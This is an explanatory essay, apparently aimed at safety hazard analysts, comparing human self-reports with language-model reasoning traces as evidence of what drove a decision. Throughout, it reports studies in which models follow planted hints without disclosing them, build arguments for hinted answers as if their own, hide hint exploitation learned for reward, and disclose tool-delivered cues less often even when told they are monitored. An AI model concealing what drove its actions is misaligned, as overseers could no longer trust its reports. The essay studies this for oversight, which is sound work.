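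These doubts weaken the claim that people know nothing about their own decisions, but they matter less for safety. An engineer laying out options on a control panel needs to know that operators tend to pick the one on the right, and none of the shoppers' reports mentioned that.

Nisbett and Wilson also cannot show how often people's explanations are wrong in general, because they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. This limit holds even though they were not very good at predicting which factors would matter. The same caution applies to the experiments on language models.

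### Hints in a model's prompt

Turpin and colleagues introduced the design for language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions with a bias built into the prompt. In some prompts, the position of the correct answers in the worked examples followed a pattern, and in others the user suggested an answer. The biases shifted the models' answers, but the models justified those answers on other grounds in their traces.

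In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to models trained to reason at length. They ran each question from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with and without a hint. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they counted the hint as used, correcting for chance, and checked whether the trace acknowledged it. When a hint was used, the trace acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. In a separate experiment, models were trained to exploit hints for reward, and their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

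Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the design with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and they changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. One of the six hints moved the wrong answer to position A, and the other five added text. Young measured disclosure in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, any trace that a keyword search found to mention the hint counted as disclosure, and a panel of three models judged the rest.

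| Text added to the question | Disclosure according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure according to the keyword search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags contain this answer as the key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
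| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models were least likely to disclose deference to an expert or to their own supposed earlier answer, and most likely to disclose rule-breaking. Young had expected the lowest disclosure rates for less obvious hints, such as the data tags. One possible reason for the pattern is that safety training encourages models to comment on anything that looks unethical. This is mildly encouraging for monitoring for misconduct, but hazard analysts are more often concerned with ordinary influences, such as an operator's opinion or a previous setting, the kind the models tended to omit.

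The rates also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, and had little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of the hints it used, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure. The definition made a large difference for the professor hint. Almost every trace that followed the professor mentioned the professor, but the stricter judge accepted only about half of them as showing that the opinion decided the answer. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the model, the wording of the hint and the judge.

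Moving the answer to position A is the hint most like the stocking study, and it has the least evidence. It changed the model's choice in only 186 cases, and Young left these out of the comparison because the hint added no text for a classifier to look for.

In a rough keyword search, Young also found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but in only 28.6% of the answers that users see. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. An analyst who has only the answer and any justification it includes may therefore miss an influence that is clear in the trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a variant that plants the cause inside the trace. The inserted reasoning reliably changed the answers, but the models rarely cited it in their explanations. When the inserted reasoning was extreme,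 Qwen3-235B cited it in 17.9% of cases.

### Newer models and more realistic cues

More capable models do not necessarily disclose more. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using only questions that each model could normally answer correctly, so that a switch to the hinted answer was unlikely to be a guess. All eleven followed simple hints more often than chance, and often did not say so. They followed a hint without disclosing it more often than they chose the same answer with no hint, by margins ranging from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 to 38 points for GPT-5.5.

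How often a model followed hints did not predict how often it disclosed them. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but disclosed them at about the average rate, while GPT-5.5 was only moderately susceptible and disclosed them least often. An analyst should therefore measure the two rates separately.

Dhoot and colleagues also looked at where the omissions come from by testing versions of the open model OLMo 3 saved at successive stages of training. After the stage in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, it followed hints most often but was also most open about doing so. In many traces it worked out the correct answer, noted that the hint disagreed, and gave the hinted answer anyway. After the next stage, which trains the model towards preferred responses, it followed fewer hints but was more likely to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own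 conclusion. Constructing an argument in this way is close to what Nisbett and Wilson thought people do.

A model that controls equipment is more likely to be influenced by a log, an email or a sensor report it has fetched with a tool than by a professor's opinion in its instructions. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*. The models answered contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and each prompt included evidence of the user's leanings. This evidence appeared in either the user's message or a tool result. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as a browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

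Gema and colleagues counted a trace as disclosing the preference only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. For all 15 models, traces recorded this decision less often when the same text came through a tool rather than in a user message, and less often when the preference was implicit. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

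This experiment establishes the cue's influence less firmly than the hint experiments do. Gema and colleagues counted answers that took the user's side on questions where the same model had not committed to a side without the cue. The model might have given some of those answers anyway, which could inflate the number of omissions. But that would not easily explain why disclosure was less frequent when the same words came through a tool. Ordinary hint experiments therefore probably overstate the disclosure rate for a controller that gets most of its feedback through tools.

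### What an omitted hint means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these experiments wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful. Any short account of a network's computation leaves things out, so a trace can omit the hint and still describe other reasoning that affected the answer. They tested three small models and found that traces that failed the hint test often passed other faithfulness tests.

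They also sampled many traces for the same question, since a hint left out of one trace only for brevity might appear in another. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in data tags or visual markers. An analyst could easily resample to look for influences that the original trace omitted, but this seems to work only for the kinds of influence people normally acknowledge.

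Whether an explanation is incomplete or unfaithful matters for judging a model's honesty, but it matters less for a loss scenario, which will lack the decisive factor either way.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, made a stronger reply in 2025. Its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* first points out a flaw in Anthropic's early hint experiments, which gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint to the right answer. If a model got a question wrong without the hint and right with it, Anthropic assumed that the hint was responsible. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on the same questions without hints, and it corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers on the second attempt. A trace can omit a hint the model never used and still be faithful. Chen and colleagues corrected for guesses spread evenly over the options, but METR notes that a model may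 rule out one or two options before guessing among the rest. Young counted every switch to the hinted answer, so some of the omissions in that study may involve hints the model never used.

To avoid this, METR used difficult maths problems with whole-number answers that a model could hardly guess. It kept only the problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without help. It then wrote 131 clues, some of which gave the answer outright and some of which required work. One clue, a note in a programmer's log, gave the expected answer as the length of a certain phrase plus 4,002.

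METR judged the traces by two standards. The strict one required the model to acknowledge the clue in its trace. The relaxed one also accepted a trace that showed every major step from the clue to the answer, even if the model misdescribed where the steps came from. For example, one prompt made a model write like a caveman who gets his answers by counting stars. The star story was false, but the trace still contained the calculation that led from the clue to 92.

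Traces were unreliable by the strict standard, even with complex clues, but by the relaxed standard they almost never failed when the model needed its trace to use the clue. METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 such runs. It also gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the trace but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well with clues that the solver could understand at a glance.

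The result for complex clues fits the serial argument, and Dhoot and colleagues found something similar. When a hint was a rule that the model had to work out, the rate at which most of their models followed it without saying so fell close to the baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed such hints but almost always said so. Dhoot and colleagues could not tell whether the other models were unable to work out the hint or were less likely to act on it after working it out. The models also differed in which tasks were hard for them. Most needed a trace to multiply long numbers, but Opus 4.8 hardly did.

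The success of METR's detector is harder to repeat in a control room. In the runs with clues, the model could not solve the problem on its own, so its trace contained no real derivation, and a reader who knows mathematics can see that one is missing. But there is nearly always a respectable reason to leave a second chiller off, and a trace that gives this reason looks the same whether or not it influenced the decision. METR also had to instruct the models firmly to use the clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore. It accepts that traces may reveal little about simple behaviour, such as taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a CV, and many routine control decisions are similarly simple.

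### Factors that nobody planted

Contradictory answers can expose an unreported influence even when the prompt contains no planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", which cannot both have the answer no. Gemini 2.5 Flash said in 198 of 200 attempts that the Ajay River in India is not south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In the trace shown in the paper, it compared the hemispheres correctly. When the places were reversed, the answer should have been yes, but the model still said no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one trace, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In other cases, models gave the same film different release dates to support the same answer to both questions.

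Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten answers to each question in 4,834 pairs. They counted a pair only if the model was much more accurate on one version than the other and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had 0.04%, or two pairs.

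The 0.04% is not comparable with the same model's 25% disclosure rate and does not show that its traces are nearly always complete, because Arcuschin and colleagues counted only large, consistent contradictions on questions with no hint to follow. Their evidence about the cause is also weaker than evidence from an experiment that plants one. The models may have leaned towards an answer and then justified it, or the change of wording may have led them to recall different facts. Tests of the models' internal states detected part of the bias before the reasoning began, which favours the first explanation, but Arcuschin and colleagues do not consider the matter settled.

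Mirrored questions are still useful because they can reveal an influence that nobody suspected. If a controller isolates pump A, but isolates pump B when the log lists the pumps in reverse order, then the order has affected the decision, whatever the traces contain.

Even when an experimenter plants the cause, the analyst learns more about the control algorithm from how decisions change than from the model's report. In the cooling-plant example, rerunning the case without the cost instruction was enough to show that cost affected the decision. The disclosure rate also indicates how often traces leave out this one factor.

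Disclosure also doesn't show how the factor affected the answer. A model that follows a professor's wrong answer may have come to believe it, which is a fault in the process model. Or it may have worked out the correct answer and given the professor's anyway, as OLMo 3 did at one stage of its training, which is a fault in the control algorithm. A trace that mentions the professor fits both explanations unless it also records the answer the model reached on its own.

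The rates also don't transfer easily from one factor to another. With the same 12 models and Young's stricter judge, disclosure rates ranged from 35.5% to 79.4% between hints that differed only in their wording. An analyst could use a measured rate to calculate how much less to suspect a factor that a trace doesn't mention, but only if the factor is much like the one in the experiment. No disclosure rate applies to a factor that nobody thought to test. Nisbett and Wilson, for example, had not planned to test position. They tried to influence the shoppers with the smell of the garments, which didn't work, and found the position effect by counting which garments people chose.

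## Experiments that add, remove or alter the report

Some experiments change the report and leave the task alone. People solve the same problems silently and while thinking aloud, and the experimenter compares their accuracy and speed. With a language model, the experimenter can also delete, truncate or rewrite the reasoning trace and check whether the answer changes. Planting a cause in the task tests only whether the report mentions that cause, but these experiments don't require guessing beforehand what might have influenced the decision.

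### People working aloud and in silence

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, paid 24 students to solve four kinds of problem. Each student solved one kind in silence, one while thinking aloud, and two with a report right after each problem. Russo and colleagues chose the problems to test Ericsson and Simon's theory, which predicts that thinking aloud is safe for some and risky for others.

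| Problem | Effect on accuracy expected from the theory | Change in accuracy when thinking aloud | Typical time in silence and aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three three-digit numbers mentally | Possible harm, because the sum fills short-term memory | Down 14 percentage points | 14.8 and 15.9 seconds |
| Rearranging five letters into a word | None | No reliable change | 14.2 and 20.4 seconds |
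| Choosing the better of two gambles | None | Up 20 percentage points | 33.8 and 41.2 seconds |
| Completing a pattern of figures (Raven's matrices) | Possible change, because people must turn pictures into words | No reliable change | 35.8 and 38.4 seconds |

The theory did not predict these results well. Ericsson and Simon had warned that talking could disrupt a task with a heavy memory load, so the drop in addition was not very surprising. But the theory also implied that talking would not affect the gambles and might affect the matrices. Yet the matrices were the only problems with no reliable change in accuracy or time.

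A typical gamble problem offered a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30. Finding the better bet takes tedious multiplication, which people working in silence tend to simplify. Russo and colleagues suggest that students took more care because they knew someone would hear their mistakes, though they call this speculation. If they are right, an operator may also drop their usual shortcuts while a hazard analyst is listening. The operator would then honestly report a procedure they don't normally follow, and the analyst could miss hazards that the shortcuts create.

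Russo and colleagues consider slower responses mostly harmless, because few psychological theories predict timing in such detail. But delays can matter in hazard analysis, where a control action can be unsafe because it comes too late. The students took 44% longer on an anagram when they thought aloud, so a think-aloud session is a poor guide to whether an operator would have acted in time.

The reports that students gave afterwards were also less complete. Students who had only their own answer as a reminder made 74% fewer statements about the matrices than students who thought aloud, and 25% fewer about addition. They also lost 82% of the early steps but only 30% of the final ones. An operator questioned after an incident may similarly remember what they concluded about a valve but not the readings that led to it.

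Students made more statements when they were shown the original problem again, but for addition they seem to have made too many. They averaged 13.3 statements per problem, compared with 10.1 for students who thought aloud. (The paper's text lists this among the decreases, but the averages show an increase.) Russo and colleagues suspect that students reconstructed some steps from the problem in front of them. The evidence is indirect because it uses the think-aloud record as the standard, and thinking aloud had disrupted this task. Some of the extra statements could be genuine thoughts that the other students never voiced.

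Even a report given after a task can affect how the task is done, if the person expects to give it. In some tasks, students who worked in silence but expected to report afterwards performed differently from students who did not expect to. This would apply to an operator who knows that a debriefing follows every shift, but not to one who has an unexpected accident.

Russo and colleagues conclude that theory cannot guarantee that thinking aloud leaves a task unchanged, so the only assurance is to test it against a comparison group that does the same task in silence. They still recommend the method, and write that "nothing can match" its insights into how people think. They also note that their own test could miss a largely wrong protocol, because people are unlikely to misreport the final answer and accuracy could stay the same. An unchanged score therefore shows only that talking probably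 did no harm.

### What happens on average

The larger body of evidence is more favourable to thinking aloud. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who thought aloud during a task with people who did the same task in silence. The average effect of thinking aloud on performance was r = −0.03, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This held after accounting for the type of task, including whether it was mainly visual. People who had to explain or describe their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence. Both thinking aloud and explaining or describing thoughts tended to slow people down.

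This result supports the distinction Ericsson and Simon drew between voicing thoughts and explaining them. Ericsson co-wrote both the theory and the test of it, but the result is based on many other people's experiments.

The two papers' findings conflict less than they seem to. Russo and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between thinking aloud and silence when they combined all four tasks, because a gain on the gambles and a loss on addition largely cancelled out. An average near zero is good evidence that thinking aloud has no general effect on performance, but we can infer little from it about the effect in a particular control room.

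The effect can also depend on the speaker's age. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019), a review, describes a study in which thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on Raven's matrices by an average of 11 IQ points but did not raise younger adults' scores. It had no effect on three other tasks. The researchers suspected that talking helped the older adults ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence for this.

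Small additions to the instructions, such as asking how sure someone is, can also affect performance. In one of Double and Birney's own experiments, rating their confidence after each matrix problem helped participants who were already confident in their reasoning and hurt those who weren't, even after allowing for differences in ability. An analyst who wants to know how confident an operator is would do better to ask after the task than to interrupt it.

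### Why the same comparison reads differently for a model

If an operator normally works in silence, the analyst wants to understand how they work in silence. If giving a report changes how the operator works, it contaminates the measurement, because the analyst has recorded a different way of doing the job.

When a model always writes a trace in service, there is no silent performance for the trace to distort. The trace is part of the controller, so deleting it produces a different controller. If performance then changes, the trace was contributing to it. An unchanged answer is the worrying result, because it means the model didn't need the trace to reach that answer and probably didn't make its decision there.

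This inference is only probable, because a model may reach one answer by several routes at once, as Barez and colleagues point out. The written reasoning may still have been one cause of the answer, but correcting a fault in it might not change the model's behaviour.

The difference depends on how the controller normally works, not on whether it is a person or a machine. Two pilots who call out each check would probably perform differently if an experimenter silenced them, so an analyst should study them while they talk. Russo and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own silent baseline, because people doing real work may be as keen to avoid mistakes as students with an audience. Silence in a laboratory is therefore not always the more natural condition.

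### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

The standard tests for models come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used an Anthropic chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 traces for each question. Each test checks for a different way a trace could mislead a reader.

| Alteration | Problem it could reveal | Result |
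|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short after each sentence and ask for the answer | The model had settled on its answer before it finished writing | The full trace changed under 10% of answers on three sets of science questions, but over 60% on algebra problems |
| Insert a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue from there | The model ignores what it has written | Nearly the same ranking of tasks |
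| Have a model that has not seen the question reword the start of the trace | The phrasing carries a hidden code | Accuracy almost unchanged |
| Replace the trace with rows of dots | The benefit comes from extra room for computation | No gain in accuracy from the dots |

One algebra question asked what share of a population owned at least four televisions, given that 30% owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. In its original trace, the model multiplied the two figures and correctly got 7.2%. After the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%. In this case, the written working affected the answer.

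A trace can change a model's answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, writing a trace raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the model's answers depended on the trace more than on any other set except the algebra problems. The trace must have turned some wrong answers right and about as many right answers wrong. An analyst who compares only success rates with and without a trace could therefore miss a large effect on individual decisions, which matter in hazard analysis.

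Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a trace more often than one with 175 billion. On sums, models relied on the trace less when they were larger and when the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer who needs faithful reasoning might choose a less capable model. That choice is awkward for a controller, because the weaker model may also make more dangerous mistakes.

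Changing how the model reasons may be a better option. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tried this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) by having models break a question into smaller questions and answer those first. When the researchers corrupted this reasoning, the models changed their final answers much more often than they did with a corrupted ordinary trace.

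In these older results, the traces averaged four sentences, while current reasoning models can write for pages, and the finding about dots no longer holds for some of the newest models. Researchers still use the tests, but often score them more crudely than the evidence allows. In their study of hints, Zaman and Srivastava used a version that replaces the whole trace with just three dots, and counted the trace as faithful if the answer changed and unfaithful if it didn't.

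A model may have used its report even if altering the report leaves the answer unchanged, because it may have had a second way to reach that answer. A changed answer doesn't show that the model relied on the report either, since the change may be only a reaction to unusual input. Lanham and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly on two sets of questions when they added more dots, and suggest that the model was trained on little such text.

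The inserted-mistake test has a similar weakness. Because the model goes on writing after the mistake, it may correct the error and reach the same final answer. The test counts the unchanged answer against the trace, even though the model used the trace to make the correction.

### Testing one step at a time

An analyst usually wants to know whether a particular sentence mattered, such as the one in the cooling-plant trace about cooler air arriving within the hour. Deleting the whole trace cannot show this.

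One way to test whether the sentence about the forecast affected the decision is to *resample* it, as Macar, Bogdan and colleagues recommend in *Thought Branches* (2025). The experimenter cuts the trace just before the sentence and lets the model continue from there many times. Some continuations will mention the forecast again and others won't. If the model leaves the second chiller off just as often in both groups, the sentence probably made little difference. If it starts the chiller far more often when the forecast isn't mentioned, the sentence is a good candidate for a loss scenario. The model writes all the text itself, so the trace contains no unnatural dots or inserted mistakes.

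A resampled continuation may leave out the forecast at first and bring it in three sentences later, so the experimenter has to check the rest of each continuation as well. Continuations with and without the forecast may also differ in other ways. Those without it might focus on the temperature instead, and this focus, rather than the missing forecast, could change the action.

Another method, *unlearning*, adjusts the model's parameters to remove the information stated in one step of the trace, and the experimenter then asks the question again. Unlearning is meant to stop the model from using that fact from memory, which it can still do if the sentence is only deleted from the trace. The method suits general knowledge, such as how quickly a type of building warms up, but not a forecast given in the prompt, which the experimenter can simply delete. Changing the parameters can damage other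 abilities, so a changed answer counts as evidence only if the model still handles unrelated questions normally.

### The same error with and without a trace

Some models let the user switch reasoning on or off without changing the parameters, which comes close to the comparison that Russo and colleagues made with people. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, used this switch to examine how models weigh conflicting sources. In one scenario, four people in a workplace chat disagree about what share of its customers a company keeps. One, an analyst, describes a sensible method and gives a margin of error. In some versions the margin is impossibly small. The analyst claims to know the rate to within 0.03 percentage points from data on 2,400 accounts, which is about fifty times too narrow.

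Pradhan and Goley measured reliance on the analyst with an index:

reliance = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

A score of 0 means the model's estimate matched the average of the others, and 1 means it matched the analyst's figure. If the others average 82% and the analyst claims 49%, an estimate of 54% scores 0.85.

The models almost always spotted the impossible margin when they were shown the analyst's claim alone and asked to review it, but in the group chat they mostly failed to act on it. Pradhan and Goley tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, averaging the results over this scenario and two others, about advertising and disease. With reasoning on or off, each model's reliance on impossible statistics was within 0.03 of its reliance on valid ones, so writing a reasoning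 trace did not correct the error.

The match is probably less exact than this figure suggests. On another baseline in the same paper, Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on scored 0.64 for impossible statistics and 0.72 for valid ones. The average also includes the advertising scenario, in which the models rarely identified the flaw even when they saw the claim alone. In the customer scenario, where the flaw was easiest to see, they gave the impossible statistics somewhat less weight.

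A description of a sensible method, with valid statistics, raised Qwen3-32B's reliance on the analyst by 0.24 with reasoning on and by 0.11 with it off. The differences were much smaller for the Claude models. The trace therefore affected how strongly Qwen favoured a professional-sounding source, but did not lead it to check the source's numbers.

If a model makes the same error with and without a reasoning trace, it can make the error without the trace, but it might still make it by a different route when it has one. Pradhan and Goley acknowledge this limitation in their work on the models' internal states, which they examined at the point before any reasoning began. What they found there is enough to produce the error, but something else may produce it during a long trace.

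The comparison still helps in choosing a remedy. If a pumping-station controller trusts a flow meter that reports impossibly precise readings, whether reasoning is on or off, giving it more time to reason is unlikely to help. An instruction to check the figures may not solve the problem either, and could create a new hazard by making the controller distrust good meters. When Pradhan and Goley gave Sonnet 4.5 a checklist naming the relevant kinds of statistical check, its reliance on impossible statistics fell by 0.45, but its reliance on valid ones also fell by 0.30.

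### When the action depends on the text

Evidence that an action depends on a trace is useful, but it doesn't establish that the trace means what it appears to mean. Meaningless dots can help a model reach an answer, so an answer can depend on text that contains no reasons. Rewording the trace is a partial check for a hidden code. But Lanham and colleagues measured only whether accuracy held up on exam questions, and a code that affected a few decisions could go undetected by that measure.

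A more ordinary problem is that traces usually end by stating the answer, and a model will nearly always repeat a conclusion already in its trace. Lanham and colleagues therefore reworded only the beginnings of traces. If the cooling-plant trace ends with "so one chiller is enough", changing that sentence will probably change the action. This would show that the model follows its written conclusion, but not that the forecast, which the trace gives as the reason, led to that conclusion.

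A stated reason can affect the action and still be a rationalisation. An instruction to keep costs down might lead a model to write a paragraph about cooler air, and that paragraph might then lead it to leave the chiller off. Every test that alters the paragraph would show that the action depends on it. Altering a trace tests whether the text affects the action, but a separate test is needed to find out how the situation led the model to write that text.

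An analyst who can edit both the prompt and the trace can test the two links together. The rerun without the cost instruction, in which the model started the chiller, already shows that the instruction mattered. The analyst can then delete the instruction again but paste in the old trace, which mentions only the forecast. If the chiller stays off, the old trace is enough to produce that action, and the instruction could have affected the action by shaping what the model wrote. If the chiller starts, the instruction was affecting the action directly and not just through the trace. Neither result would support a loss scenario based on the forecast alone.

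A trace can also contain a true and relevant statement that the model fails to act on. In one of Pradhan and Goley's examples, Opus 4.5 wrote that the analyst's margin was "extraordinarily narrow" and unrealistic for customer data, then called the same figure the most methodologically rigorous and adopted it. In the customer scenario, Opus questioned the impossible statistic in 15.4% of its traces but still endorsed the analyst in 65% of those. Sonnet 4.5 questioned it in 29.4% of its traces and endorsed the analyst in 48% of those.

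In STPA's terms, the warning had reached the process model but did not govern the control algorithm. An analyst who searched the traces for signs that the controller had detected a faulty meter would find some, and might wrongly conclude that it would stop using the meter. The analyst therefore has to check the controller's action as well as its text.

Most of these tests need more access than an ordinary customer has. Editing a trace requires a model that accepts a trace written by someone else, and unlearning requires access to the model's parameters. Pradhan and Goley could not include OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in their trace analysis because their only access to it was through a service that did not return its reasoning. An analyst without a trace can still vary the prompt and observe the model's actions.

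## Explanations requested after the decision

After an incident, an analyst is likely to ask first "why did you do that?" and then "what would you have done if the situation had been different?" The second answer is a prediction that the analyst can test by setting up that situation, whereas the first describes a past decision that no one can observe again.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs each person saw, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

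Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those who later claimed to have noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. People noticed more swaps when they could take as long as they liked to choose, but they still caught no more than 27% of swaps between dissimilar faces at the time. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that later interviews had ruled out that participants had noticed but were afraid to say so.

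Some of the reasons they gave could not have been true. A person who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair, which only the woman in the swapped photograph had. A few reasons fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Raters who did not know which reports followed a swap found those reports just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. People questioned their motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of reports. An investigator who listens for hesitation would therefore miss nearly all of these invented reasons.

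This is stronger evidence than the stocking study, where nobody could tell which shoppers had given a wrong reason. Here, anyone who explained the choice by the dark hair was wrong about their own decision. The experiment shows that people can invent reasons when someone misleads them about what they chose, and that invented reasons sound like any others. It doesn't establish a more radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, on which people invent most of their reasons, including those for choices they really made.

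Choosing between strangers' faces also matters little, whereas an operator would probably remember shutting down a reactor. But they might not remember which of two identical alarms they silenced first. If the log lists the alarms in the wrong order and the operator reads it before the interview, they may explain a choice they didn't make.

### The guided interview

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 students. Each student was meant to have three swaps. In two of them, the experimenter handed over the wrong photograph and asked why the student had chosen it, as before. In the other, the photograph stayed face down while an interviewer took the student back through the choice for 17 to 45 minutes.

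Students first had to recall the experimenter's voice and picture the two faces as they had seen them. The interviewer then asked questions that suggested no answer, such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?" and "what do you look at first?", and never asked "why". If a student began to justify the choice or describe how they usually choose, the interviewer brought them back to this occasion.

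Students detected 16 of 48 swaps (33%) when the experimenter asked the ordinary question, close to the earlier result for people with unlimited time. After the guided interview they detected 20 of 25 (80%), though the paper gives the number of guided interviews as 24 in one place and 25 in another. Only 8 of the 25 students recognised the swap as soon as they turned the photograph over; the other detections came when the experimenter asked about the experiment or revealed the trick. The immediate detection rate was still about three times the rate without the interview (5 of 48).

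The interviewer knew which photographs were wrong and could have hinted at this. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the interviewer never described the faces, which readers can check in the transcripts, and that using a second person would have changed the card trick.

A more serious problem is that students who got the ordinary question explained their choice while looking at the wrong face, while students in the guided interview had no face in front of them. Some of the guided interview's benefit may have come from recalling the choice before seeing false evidence about it. The experiment did not separate the two effects because it had no group that answered "why" with the photograph face down.

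Detecting a swap also shows only that a person remembers which face they picked. One student described holding the first face in mind and laying it over the second "like a tracing". That description may be accurate, but the experiment could not confirm it. The guided interview is better supported as a way to recover what an operator did than why they did it.

An analyst with no training in the technique can still apply part of it by asking the operator to recount the sequence of events before showing them the log. The critical decision method, an interview technique for working experts, also starts from one real incident rather than from how the person usually works.

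### Stated weights and fitted weights

An operator may truthfully say that both temperature and price affected a decision without saying which mattered more. To find out, researchers ask people to judge many cases in which several cues vary, then use regression to estimate how much each cue affected the judgments. *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviews early work using this method. To test self-insight, researchers also ask people how much weight they gave each cue. *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes this as recovering two policies, one from the person's judgments and one from their description, and comparing them.

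Suppose a human operator runs a building's cooling plant, and the analyst wants to know how temperature and electricity price affect the decision to start a second chiller. The analyst makes up four cases and asks how likely, on a scale from 0 to 100, the operator would be to start it in each.

| Temperature | Electricity price | Operator's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | Low | 60 |
| Cool | High | 20 |
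| Warm | Low | 90 |
| Warm | High | 30 |

Regression finds the formula whose predictions have the smallest total squared error. If "cool" and "low" count as −1, and "warm" and "high" count as +1, the formula is:

predicted rating = 50 + (10 × temperature) − (25 × price)

Going from cool to warm raises the prediction by 20 points, and going from a low price to a high one lowers it by 50. Temperature accounts for 29% of the combined 70 points and price for 71%, but the operator says the decision is about 70% temperature and 30% price. An analyst who relied on the stated weights would underestimate the danger of a warm day with expensive electricity.

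The formula predicts ratings of 65, 15, 85 and 35, each five points off. It accounts for 97% of the variation in the ratings (R²). Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) explain that researchers treat R² as a measure of how consistently a person uses the cues, and the remainder as inconsistency. But the remainder can also come from using the wrong kind of formula. In this example, a high price lowers the rating by 40 points when it is cool and by 60 when it is warm, but the formula adds separate effects for price and temperature, so it must lower the rating by the same amount in both cases.

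Even a mismatch this large doesn't prove that the operator lacks self-knowledge. If "cool" meant 24 degrees and "warm" meant 27, temperature varied too little to affect the ratings much, and the operator may have been thinking of afternoons at 35 degrees. Using real logs instead of made-up cases can make the effects of temperature and price hard to separate by regression, because electricity may be most expensive on the hottest afternoons.

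The operator might follow a rule, such as leaving the chiller off at peak prices unless an alarm sounds, rather than combine weighted cues. Doherty and colleagues say that hundreds of studies have found fitted formulas useful even where they do not match the mental operations behind the judgments. This fits the idea that a human control algorithm is an analyst's description of what someone tends to do. But it also means that an operator who correctly describes their own rule may look wrong when a researcher compares that description with the formula.

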